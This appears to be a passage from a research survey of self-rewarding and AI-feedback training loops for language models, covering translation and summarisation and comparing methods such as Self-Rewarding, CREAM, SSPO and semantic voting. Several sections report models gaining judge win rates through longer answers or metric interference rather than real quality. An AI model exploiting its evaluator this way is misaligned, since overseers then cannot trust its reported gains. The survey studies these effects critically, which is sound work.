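Combining several metrics, as both Tencent's reward and WMT's ranking did, helps only when the metrics make different mistakes. In Egyptian Arabic, the two language-model judges rated Shy-hunyuan-MT less favourably than the three trained metrics did, but the trained metrics outweighed them in the combined ranking. A developer could instead discard any pair on which the metrics disagree, but this would lose a lot of data. When Kocmi and colleagues divided the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten bands, at least two of the metrics differed by six bands or more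 on about 24% of the translations.

It is better to test the final model with a held-out metric than with the one used in training, and Xu and colleagues did a version of this with CPO. But this works poorly when the two metrics are related. Tencent did not include MetricX in its reward, yet Shy-hunyuan-MT still got the highest MetricX score of any system in Egyptian Arabic. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, and found that filtering data or choosing outputs with one metric also distorted the scores of related metrics that nobody had optimised for. A held-out metric therefore needs to differ from the training metric in both its design and the data it learned from.

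A prompted language model is a more independent check on a trained metric, as the Czech scores suggest, and it need not be large or expensive. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of translation systems more closely than trained metrics did. The WMT findings paper on the 2026 evaluation task, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*. But ranking systems is easier than comparing individual translations, where the order of presentation can affect a prompted judge. In the Chinese test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 17% to 18% of comparisons when the two translations swapped places, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in about half. Running every comparison both ways reduces the effect of this bias but doubles the number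 of calls, to 56 for a pool of eight translations. A prompted judge also stops being independent if developers train against it, as Tencent did.

Penalties for repetition, wrong length or the wrong language are easy to apply and effective, but only against faults someone has already noticed. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT therefore invited researchers to write examples designed to make the metrics fail, mixed these into the test data and returned the scores to the researchers for analysis.

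Human checks remain the most reliable way to catch a fault that all the automatic judges share, but they have problems too. In 2025, some of the Serbian annotators marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then gave such passages scores from 10 to 90 points. Still, checking a finished system takes much less work than labelling its training data. At the average speeds that Kocmi and colleagues report, rating one system took annotators about nine hours for English–Japanese and four and a half for Egyptian Arabic.

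## How does a model train on its own grades, and for how many rounds does it improve?

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them and learns from the grades. Each pass through this cycle is a round. Small models have often improved for a single round and then levelled off or got worse. With checks on the reliability of their grades, or with more outside help, they have improved for three or four rounds, and few experiments ran for more. The best-known experiments trained models to answer general questions rather than to translate or summarise, and most of the win rates came from GPT-4 models' judgements.

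### The original loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model not yet trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a collection of answers that people had written and ranked. One set contained 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers, and the other contained 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked the answers but not scored them, so the researchers had a model write scores and reasons for the grading examples and kept only those that agreed with the human ranking.

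Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The answer with the highest grade became the winner of a preference pair and the one with the lowest became the loser. Prompts on which these grades were equal dropped out.
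5. DPO trained the model on the pairs, and the new version wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

Under the grading prompt, an answer can earn up to five points. It earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for answering the basics usefully. The fourth point requires a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer, and the fifth requires an expert answer with nothing superfluous. Training uses only the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, so if four answers average 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0, it uses the first and the last.

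The model's agreement with people depended heavily on the wording of this prompt. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it used this prompt to put 65% of answer pairs in the same order as people did. With another five-point prompt, which described each score as a separate category, it agreed with people on only 27%. Yuan and colleagues therefore used human rankings both to choose the grading prompt and to teach the model how to use it.

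| | Before the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Maths, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

GPT-4 gave the marks out of 10 and decided the win rates on the 805 prompts of a test called AlpacaEval 2. The first of the paper's three iterations is the fine-tuning on the seed data, so the model trained on its own grades for only two rounds.

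The improvement in judging attracted attention because the loop did not train the model to grade. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But the two rounds added only 3 points of agreement, after the human-ranked examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. With only 541 graded answers in the test set, some of those 3 points could be chance. The test also used answers written by people, whereas the loop depends on ranking the model's own answers, which probably differ less in quality.

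Answer length and win rate both more than doubled. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so the win rate overstates the improvement by an unknown amount, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that later versions did better against a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers. This suggests that the improvement was at least partly real, though people can also prefer longer answers.

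Maths and reasoning improved least. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The model got slightly worse on some tests with fixed answers. Over the two rounds, its score fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. The training prompts did not target these skills, so the drops are not surprising, but they show that GPT-4 can increasingly prefer a model's answers without those answers becoming more correct.

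The model needed losing answers as well as winning ones to improve, as in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 11,254 of its own answers that had earned full marks, it did no better than before. When they left out the grading examples, the model gave most answers a 4, so few prompts produced a usable pair. The first round yielded 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the model improved much less.

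### Training the judge as well

If the model gets better at writing but not at grading, its grades will eventually stop being useful. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the model a third role as a meta-judge that compares its own gradings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on the original study's grading examples.

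In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare its gradings in pairs, deciding which applied the five-point scale more accurately. The model saw each pair in both orders. If it favoured the grading shown first, that grading's wins counted for less. The researchers turned the wins into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring grading to the lowest. The 2024 version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds that the model favoured longer gradings when comparing them, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning grading was too long.

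They controlled the length of answers too. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest grades for a prompt. Every answer with a grade of at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as about equally good, and the shortest of these becomes the winner. With grades from 2.5 to 4.5 and $\rho = 0.25$, any answer at 4.0 or above could win. The loser is the longest answer in a matching band at the bottom, which here runs from 2.5 to 3.0.

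The table compares this method with self-rewarding training that used the same length control but no meta-judge. GPT-4 models judged both tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
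| **AlpacaEval 2** | | | | | |
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| **Arena-Hard** | | | | | |
| Self-rewarding | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| With meta-judge | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

The average answer hardly got longer, going from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, so the gains on AlpacaEval 2 are more convincing than those in the original study. The final model also slightly outscored one from a similar loop that used a separate reward model trained on a large amount of human and GPT-4 data. For this kind of test, a model's own grades can apparently be as useful as those from a specialised reward model.

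The case for the meta-judge is weaker. Self-rewarding with length control alone gained 10 of the 14 points on AlpacaEval 2. After round 3, the scores with and without the meta-judge were less than a point apart, and most of the meta-judge's advantage appeared in round 4. But the researchers trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2, so a better judge should already have raised scores in round 3. On Arena-Hard, the final difference of 1.8 points is within the margin of error.

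Wu and colleagues say their results point towards self-improvement without human supervision. But their starting model had already been through Meta's own training, and the grading examples came from human rankings.

### When a small model's grades are unreliable

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for longer on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about seven or eight billion parameters, and found that the gains soon disappeared. Models of this size graded poorly when prompted to act as judges, and performance fell from the first round. The researchers therefore replaced the grading prompt with the log-ratio from DPO, which grades an answer highly if training has made it more likely. This needs no rubric, but the model keeps reinforcing whatever the earlier training taught it, including any mistakes.

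The method's full name is Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model, and it reduces the effect of unreliable grades by checking them against those of the previous round's model. Both models rank the same five answers. Five answers make ten pairs, and if the models agree on eight of them and disagree on two, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. Training then uses each preference pair both ways round:

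$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C) \log \sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider margin. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = C$, so with a consistency rate of 0.8 the model has no reason to become more than 80% sure of its choice.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of questions about science, social situations and school maths. The questions have answer keys, so these results don't depend on another model's grades. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.

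| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and was below its starting point after three. CREAM peaked after three rounds and then lost about a point. GPT-4o also rated CREAM's answers higher in direct comparisons.

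It is less clear why CREAM works. Wang and colleagues describe it as learning mainly from pairs on which the grades are consistent, but their algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same weight. They also report an average of only 0.39 for the first round, a value at which the loss favours the reverse of the model's own labels. Accuracy still rose, so the gain in that round can't have come simply from trusting reliable grades. The low figure may be a side effect of the method, since the first round had no earlier log-ratio to compare with and the researchers used the starting model's plain probabilities instead.

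Llama-2, the weaker model, started at 49.4% accuracy. After two rounds, plain self-rewarding had lowered this to 40.1% and CREAM had raised it to 50.5%. Training with an external reward model, helped by the correct answers, reached 59.4%. Llama-2 could therefore write much better answers than it usually gave, but it couldn't identify them. For Llama-3, CREAM finished slightly ahead of the external reward model, so the model's own judging was not always what limited improvement.

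### Two grades from the same model

A model can grade an answer by responding to a grading prompt or through its DPO log-ratio. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared these two signals in Mistral-7B. The signals disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, as often as they would by chance. On a standard test of preference judgements, the prompted grades were right only about 50% of the time, which is close to guessing.

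Their method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), trains the two signals to agree. For each pair of answers, if one signal gives more than a 70% probability that a particular answer is better, training moves the other signal towards that preference. DPO uses a pair only when both signals rank the same answer higher. To reduce other biases, the researchers also averaged the verdicts from two grading prompts, each with the answers in both orders, and penalised long answers in the later rounds.

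The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Who picked the winners | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by grading prompt | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| The model, by DPO log-ratio | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| An external reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| The model, with SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

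On the preference test, SCIR's agreed verdicts were more accurate than those of plain self-rewarding, though agreement alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two judges could learn the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues removed SCIR's components one at a time in the last round, and each removal lowered the score by between 1 and 2.5 points, so no single component explains the result. Scores for school maths and general knowledge barely changed over the three rounds. As in the original study, the model became better at writing answers that GPT-4 rated highly but showed no sign of improving at maths.

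Zhou and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, show that a raw win rate can be misleading. Over three rounds of plain self-rewarding, the raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% while the average answer grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0%. Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates, so their model could have followed a similar pattern, although it was ten times larger and probably a better judge.

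### Generating prompts and improved answers

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the grading with rewriting. Its method, SynPO, starts from 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. The model first learns to write a prompt from three keywords, one of which is deliberately irrelevant so that the model learns to ignore poor matches. The researchers then draw keywords from web pages, and the model uses them to write 50,000 varied prompts per round.

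The winning answers come from an "improver", a copy of the starting model trained to turn the current model's answers to the original prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The improver then rewrites the current model's answers to the new prompts. Each rewritten answer becomes the winner, and the starting model's answer to the same prompt becomes the loser. A small reward model discards pairs whose answers are too close in quality.

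After four rounds, Llama-3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, had risen from 5.4% to 32.1%, and Mistral-7B's had risen from 6.6% to 34.0%. Both models were still improving on that benchmark, but their Arena-Hard scores had peaked at round 3.

Much of this improvement came from GPT-4 Turbo. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 on the 18,000 answers, it reached 20.1%, and adding one stage of preference training on the same data brought it to 24.6%. The loop therefore added about 7.5 points beyond the best single pass. Even this may overstate the gain, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers of a model that had learned to imitate it.

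The reward model that filtered the pairs also seems to have mattered. Mistral's score on school maths fell from 34.7% to 31.1% over the four rounds, with a low of 25.3%, while Llama-3's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama-3's reward model, which was much larger and better at catching wrong answers.

Dong and colleagues also ran ordinary self-rewarding for comparison, and it improved in every round on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral-7B, the score rose from 19.5% after the first round to 26.1% after the fourth. Zhou and colleagues saw the same method peak after one round in a model of the same size. One likely reason for the difference is that Dong and colleagues used 16,000 examples from GPT-4 Turbo to teach their model to grade, while Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 grading examples. The training methods differed in other ways too, so the comparison is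 only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that seven-billion-parameter models are too small to grade themselves.

### With and without a checkable answer

More recent work on self-made rewards has focused on tasks such as maths, where a model can compare its own answers. The model solves the same problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that reached it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares this voting method with training on the true answers. Voting worked, but it mainly made single attempts more reliable, and training on the true answers still gave better results. Voting would be hard to apply to translation, because two good translations of a paragraph rarely have the same wording.

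*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to check its own answers also made it better at producing them. Yuan and colleagues reported the reverse effect, that practice at writing improved grading. However, a program with the correct answers decided whether each check was right.

For tasks without a checkable answer, some researchers have removed the judge and returned to using reference answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the reference answer itself as the reward signal. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests rewards based on how probable a model finds the reference answer. On mathematical proofs and general instructions, the best of these rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The comparison measured how well the models predicted the references, which is what SFT trains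 them to do, so it can't show whether either method led to better answers. Neither paper's reward helps a developer whose model already writes better than the references.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a training loop without references, in which an answer's reward is its probability under the current model. This loop makes already likely answers more likely, which helps only if those answers tend to be good.

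### What outsiders still supplied

All five methods reduced the need for new human labels, but none ran on the model's own output alone.

| | Seed data | Standard for choosing winners | Prompts | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 human answers and 1,630 grading examples based on human rankings | Researchers' five-point scale | Llama 2-Chat | GPT-4, with a small check by the researchers |
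| Meta-Rewarding | The same grading examples | The same scale, plus a length rule | From the original study | GPT-4 models |
| CREAM | About 3,400 human-annotated examples | DPO log-ratio, checked against the previous model | Seed prompts and benchmark training questions | Answer keys and GPT-4o |
| SCIR | Instruction data and 2,000 grading examples | Researchers' grading prompts and the DPO log-ratio | An existing dataset, Alpaca | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and answer keys |
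| SynPO | 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers | Resemblance to those answers, plus a reward model | The model, from keywords in web pages | GPT-4 Turbo and answer keys |

The training also relied on outside judgement in less obvious ways. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare successive versions of their model during training and decide when to stop. They generated their prompts with Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on more than a million human annotations. These loops can still count as self-improvement under Yang and colleagues' definition, which allows outside models.

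## What have such loops achieved in translation and summarisation?

Training on models' judgements has improved small models at both translation and summarisation, at least by the measures researchers used. But people have confirmed a gain only for summaries of Reddit posts. In translation, the evidence for loops in which a model judges its own work comes from automatic metrics and other models' judgements.

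### A model replaces the human labellers

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model labels the preference pairs, and training then proceeds as it does with human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), an early test on summaries, compared this with training on human labels, changing only who judged the summaries. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, judged the same pairs of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had judged. The model in training was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model that had learned to summarise by imitating Reddit users.

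The labelling prompt defined a good summary and described coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. PaLM 2 L first generated reasoning about the two summaries. The researchers included this reasoning in a second prompt, which the model completed with "1" or "2" for the better summary. They recorded the probability of each answer, so a label could be split 0.6 to 0.4. They also ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a labeller gives 80% to whichever summary comes second, each summary averages 50% and the label favours neither.

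Human raters then ranked the trained models' summaries without ties. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, so the second column estimates the result for summaries of equal length.

| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
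| AI feedback from a small labeller against the starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct grading by the small labeller against the starting model | 74% | 65% |

AI feedback did about as well as human feedback, at an estimated $0.06 per label instead of $0.67. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on this experiment for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation.

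The small labeller was another version of PaLM 2 XS, no larger than the model being trained. It judged poorly, agreeing with people on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Both figures overstate agreement, because the test used only pairs on which the human labellers had been confident. In 56% of pairs, the small labeller chose the same position after the summaries were swapped. Yet after adjusting for length, training on its labels worked as well as training on PaLM 2 L's. This is probably because many of its errors were random, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can average out random errors, though not consistent ones.

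In direct grading, the small labeller scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. This did better than using its labels to train a reward model, perhaps because a reward model goes out of date as the summaries change. It is less clear that direct grading beat human feedback. The length-adjusted win rate for human feedback was 61% in one round of ratings and 67% in another, so differences of a few points mean little.

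Lee and colleagues point out that the summarisation test was not strict self-improvement, because the labeller was a general-purpose version of the model and the summariser had been specially tuned. The loop also ran only once, on pairs of summaries written mostly by other models. The researchers read about a dozen examples when choosing which version of each trained model to keep.

### Revising summaries without training

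A model can also use its own judgements to fix a summary right away. In Nguyen and colleagues' LLM-ReSum loop, a model scores a summary from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and gives a short reason for each score. If any score is below 4, the model revises the summary with those reasons in the prompt. After at most three revisions, the loop returns the version whose lowest score is highest.

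Most summaries passed the first time, so average scores across five collections rose by 0.5% or less. The weak summaries improved much more. Their accuracy score rose from 3.20 to 4.25 for CNN articles, and their coverage score rose from 3.00 to 4.17 for Daily Mail articles.

The loop's design produces some of this rise, because the scores appear to come from the loop's own evaluator and the loop revises summaries until they pass that evaluator. The groups also seem tiny. If individual scores are whole numbers, the averages could come from as few as two weak summaries of arXiv papers and three of patents.

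Human raters compared first-draft and revised summaries of about 90 documents. They preferred the revision overall in 89% of cases and for coverage in 97%, but for accuracy in only 62% and for clarity in 46%. The revisions evidently added missing content, but the comparison was not adjusted for length, and longer summaries usually cover more.

These preferences are hard to reconcile with the scores. The documents were a random sample, and under the loop's rule most of their summaries should have passed unchanged, so raters would have had no difference to judge. Perhaps the researchers forced a revision for this test or sampled only revised summaries. The human result therefore supports the claim that revision helps when it happens, but not that it helps a typical summary. The paper also gives the number of raters as three in one place and 29 in another.

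The loop is also likely to fail on long documents. For government reports, the model evaluators' coverage scores barely correlated with human ratings, even when combined across three models. The loop therefore has the least guidance on the documents where models' summaries fall furthest behind people's.

### Translation models that grade themselves

*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied a simple form of self-rewarding to translation. It started with Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model not yet trained to follow instructions, and 13,130 English and Chinese sentences without translations. The model wrote several translations of each sentence and graded each one from 0 to 100, using a prompt adapted from GEMBA. It then learned from how each grade compared with the average for that sentence, as in Tencent's reinforcement learning for Shy-hunyuan-MT.

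Metric scores rose by 18% for Chinese–English and 15% for English–Chinese. Part of this gain may come from learning to output only the translation, since the starting model had no instruction training and the reward included a point for the correct format. But the trained model also outscored Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is over four times as large and already followed instructions, so it probably learned something about translation too. Adding a reward from COMET, which compares translations with human references, improved the results further, so the references contained useful information that the model's own grades had not captured.

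### Learning from corrected errors

A single grade doesn't tell a model what is wrong with a translation. In self-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), the model marks the errors and corrects them. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, tested it on Qwen2.5-14B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, translating between English and five other languages. Each round has four steps:

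1. The model translates new source texts.
2. An error detector marks each error, rates it minor or major, explains it and suggests a fix. If it finds none, the translation drops out.
3. The detector rewrites the translation using its own notes. The rewritten version becomes the winner of a preference pair and the original becomes the loser.
4. The translator trains on the pairs with DPO plus an imitation term, while the detector trains on its own annotations, including translations it had judged free of errors.

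The translator and detector start as the same model but are then trained separately, because training one model for both jobs gave worse translations. In the paper's example, the translator first rendered a Chinese text about dressing a wound as "this wrapping method is very good". The detector flagged this because the source was about how well the dressing covers the wound, and the corrected translation said the coverage was good.

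The table gives results for Chinese–English on almost 16,000 texts from ten fields, including finance, biology and fiction. For MetricX, lower is better here.

| | KIWI-XXL | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen) | 79.4 | 90.4 | 4.64 |
| After round 1 | 80.4 | 92.4 | 4.24 |
| After round 2 | 80.7 | 92.7 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 91.5 | 4.33 |

Sun and colleagues also tried the simpler method of sampling several translations and using xCOMET to pick the best and worst. This barely changed the scores, which they attribute to the samples being too similar. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got clear gains from ALMA's own samples, so the method may just need more carefully chosen pairs.

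The detector also improved. On Chinese–English translations that people had annotated, its F1, a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, rose from 41% to 55% after one round and 56% after two. Much of the gain came from a 39% drop in false alarms in the first round. The detector's original training data had contained few error-free translations, so it had learned to flag errors too often.

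This complicates two of the paper's explanations. The detector found errors in 48% of translations in the first round and 37% in the second, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a better translator. But a detector that raises fewer false alarms would also have reported fewer errors. They also attribute the small second-round gains in translation into English to a detector that had hardly improved, which doesn't fit the 14-point rise for Chinese–English. The translations may have had fewer errors left to correct.

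More rounds did not help on their own. When the researchers split the first round's 12,800 pairs across two, three or four rounds, the final model was worse than one trained on all the pairs at once.

The paper's claim that the improvements need no external human or model annotations is true only once the loop is running. The starting model had learned from about 105,000 pairs of source texts and translations and 56,000 human error annotations. GPT-4o had added explanations and suggested fixes to those annotations, and it also wrote about 19,000 corrected translations. Replacing half of the loop's pairs with GPT-4o corrections based on human annotations still raised the xCOMET score from 92.4 to 92.9.

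No metric was used to choose the winners, so the metric scores are a more independent check here than in Xu and colleagues' experiment. They are not fully independent, because xCOMET and MetricX were also trained on error annotations of the kind used to train the detector. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, the first-round system's translations won 36% of comparisons against a rival trained on xCOMET's error markings, and the rival's won 27%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no people rated the translations.

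Correcting errors may be easier than finding them. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a translation evaluator that was never trained on editing. When it rewrote translations using its own criticism, the results were about as good as when the original translator rewrote them. If correction is the easier step, an SSPO loop depends mostly on how well its detector finds errors.

### Choosing the most typical candidate

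Another approach avoids grading altogether and chooses the candidate most like the others. Researchers call this minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection. For $N$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$, each gets the score

$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j),$$

where $u$ measures how similar two candidates are. The name comes from statistics, where "risk" means expected loss. The method treats every candidate as possibly the right answer and picks the one that would, on average, be least wrong.

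*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) turns this kind of agreement into a training reward. Averaged over six translation tests, the best version scored 0.748 on COMET, compared with 0.714 for a model trained on its own grades and 0.711 for MBR selection without training. Self-grading was also sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. On XSum summaries, self-grading lowered one model's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference, from 0.362 to 0.254. That is a large drop, but XSum's references are poor, so it doesn't prove that the summaries got worse.

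MBR selection can also train a judge. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, used it to improve a detector that marks translation errors. Their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced 256 different sets of error markings for each translation. They trained the detector either to reproduce the set most similar to the rest or to prefer that set to the least similar one. They repeated this for three rounds on about 193,000 translations, then tested the detectors against human annotations from the 2024 WMT contest.

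| | Ranking systems | Ranking translations | Locating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 |
| SFT on human annotations | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 |
| MBR, round 1 | 0.842 | 0.573 | 0.925 |
| MBR, round 2 | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 |
| MBR, round 3 | 0.850 | 0.571 | 0.939 |

The MBR rows show the version that learned from winners and losers. After two rounds, it ranked systems and located errors better than the detectors trained on human annotations, and it ranked individual translations about as well. This is likely because each human annotation reflects one person's habits, while the consensus of 256 attempts cancels out much of the model's inconsistency.

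The comparison with SFT on human annotations somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because SFT made the detector worse at ranking systems than it had been before training. The method's gain over the untrained model in ranking systems was only 0.013. The improvement in locating errors is more convincing, and it also appeared on a second, stricter measure.

The third round brought no clear further benefit. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the candidates had become too alike, and the variation in the candidates' agreement scores had shrunk by a factor of about 150 over two rounds. When candidates are nearly identical, the model learns very little from choosing the most typical one.

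### Semantic voting

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the voting method from maths to translations and summaries by counting similar meanings, instead of exact matches, as votes. The model writes 64 candidates for each source text, and a small separate model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program then keeps only the largest group of similar candidates. Within that group, the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. The model trains on this pair with DPO.

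Jiang and colleagues tested this on six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the two largest models' BLEU scores for translation and ROUGE scores for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In the self-grading version, the model scored its candidates on a five-point scale like Yuan and colleagues'.

| | Start | Self-grading | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 7B** | | | |
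| German–English | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| French–English | 19.7 | 21.2 | 21.8 |
| News summaries | 16.4 | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| **Llama 8B** | | | |
| German–English | 20.2 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| French–English | 24.3 | 11.5 | 24.7 |
| News summaries | 20.7 | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The main advantage of semantic voting was stability. Self-grading sometimes helped and sometimes ruined the model. Llama, for example, ended up with a ROUGE score of 0.1, which means it had practically stopped writing usable summaries. Semantic voting improved nearly every score, though for Llama 8B the gains were too small to matter much. It also built the pairs in 0.1% to 5% of the time self-grading needed.

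Some of the larger gains may have little to do with better writing. The 3-billion-parameter Llama started with a ROUGE score of 7.2 on news summaries, while the 1-billion-parameter version started with 16.9. The larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at summarising, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Training towards typical answers would make such failures rarer.

Jiang and colleagues checked that the votes were informative. When they swapped the winners and losers, training nearly always left the model worse than before, so the improvement didn't come merely from additional training.

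### When most candidates share an error

Agreement is a good guide to quality when mistakes vary. Suppose a model writes five translations of a sentence, two correct and three wrong. Let the similarity be 0.9 between two candidates that interpret the sentence the same way and 0.6 between any others. The average scores are then:

| | Each correct candidate | Each wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three different mistakes | 0.675 | 0.60 |
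| The same mistake three times | 0.675 | 0.75 |

In the first case, a correct translation wins even though most candidates are wrong. In the second, a wrong translation wins over a correct one, so training makes the mistake more common. Sampling more candidates doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely what the model tends to produce. Semantic voting's clustering step could make the problem worse by discarding the correct minority as outliers before the vote.

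The Egyptian Arabic problem in the 2025 WMT contest would probably have been a case of this kind. If most of a model's candidate translations are in Modern Standard Arabic, a rare one in the requested dialect will agree with few of the others and lose. SSR-Zero's judge can at least be instructed to reject translations in the wrong language, which isn't possible when candidates are scored only by how well they agree.

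In summaries, the shared error is likely to be an omission. If 60 of 64 summaries leave out an important point, the four that include it will be less typical and may become the rejected examples in training. Selecting by agreement could therefore reinforce what seems to be models' most common failure on long documents. It also penalises unusually good work, such as a translator's inventive solution to a pun. None of these studies measured how often these problems occurred, but the average gains suggest that small models' mistakes on ordinary texts vary enough for agreement to help.

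### Which gains have people confirmed?

| | Loop | How researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | One round of labelling | Human raters |
| LLM-ReSum | Up to three revisions, no training | The model's own scores and human raters |
| SSR-Zero | Continuous grading during training | Metrics |
| SSPO | Two rounds | Metrics and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Iterative MBR | Three rounds | Human error annotations |
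| Semantic voting | One round | Metrics |

Lyu and colleagues' result is the only one for translation based directly on human judgement, and it concerns finding errors rather than translating. A better error detector could improve a loop such as SSPO, but they did not use theirs to train a translator.

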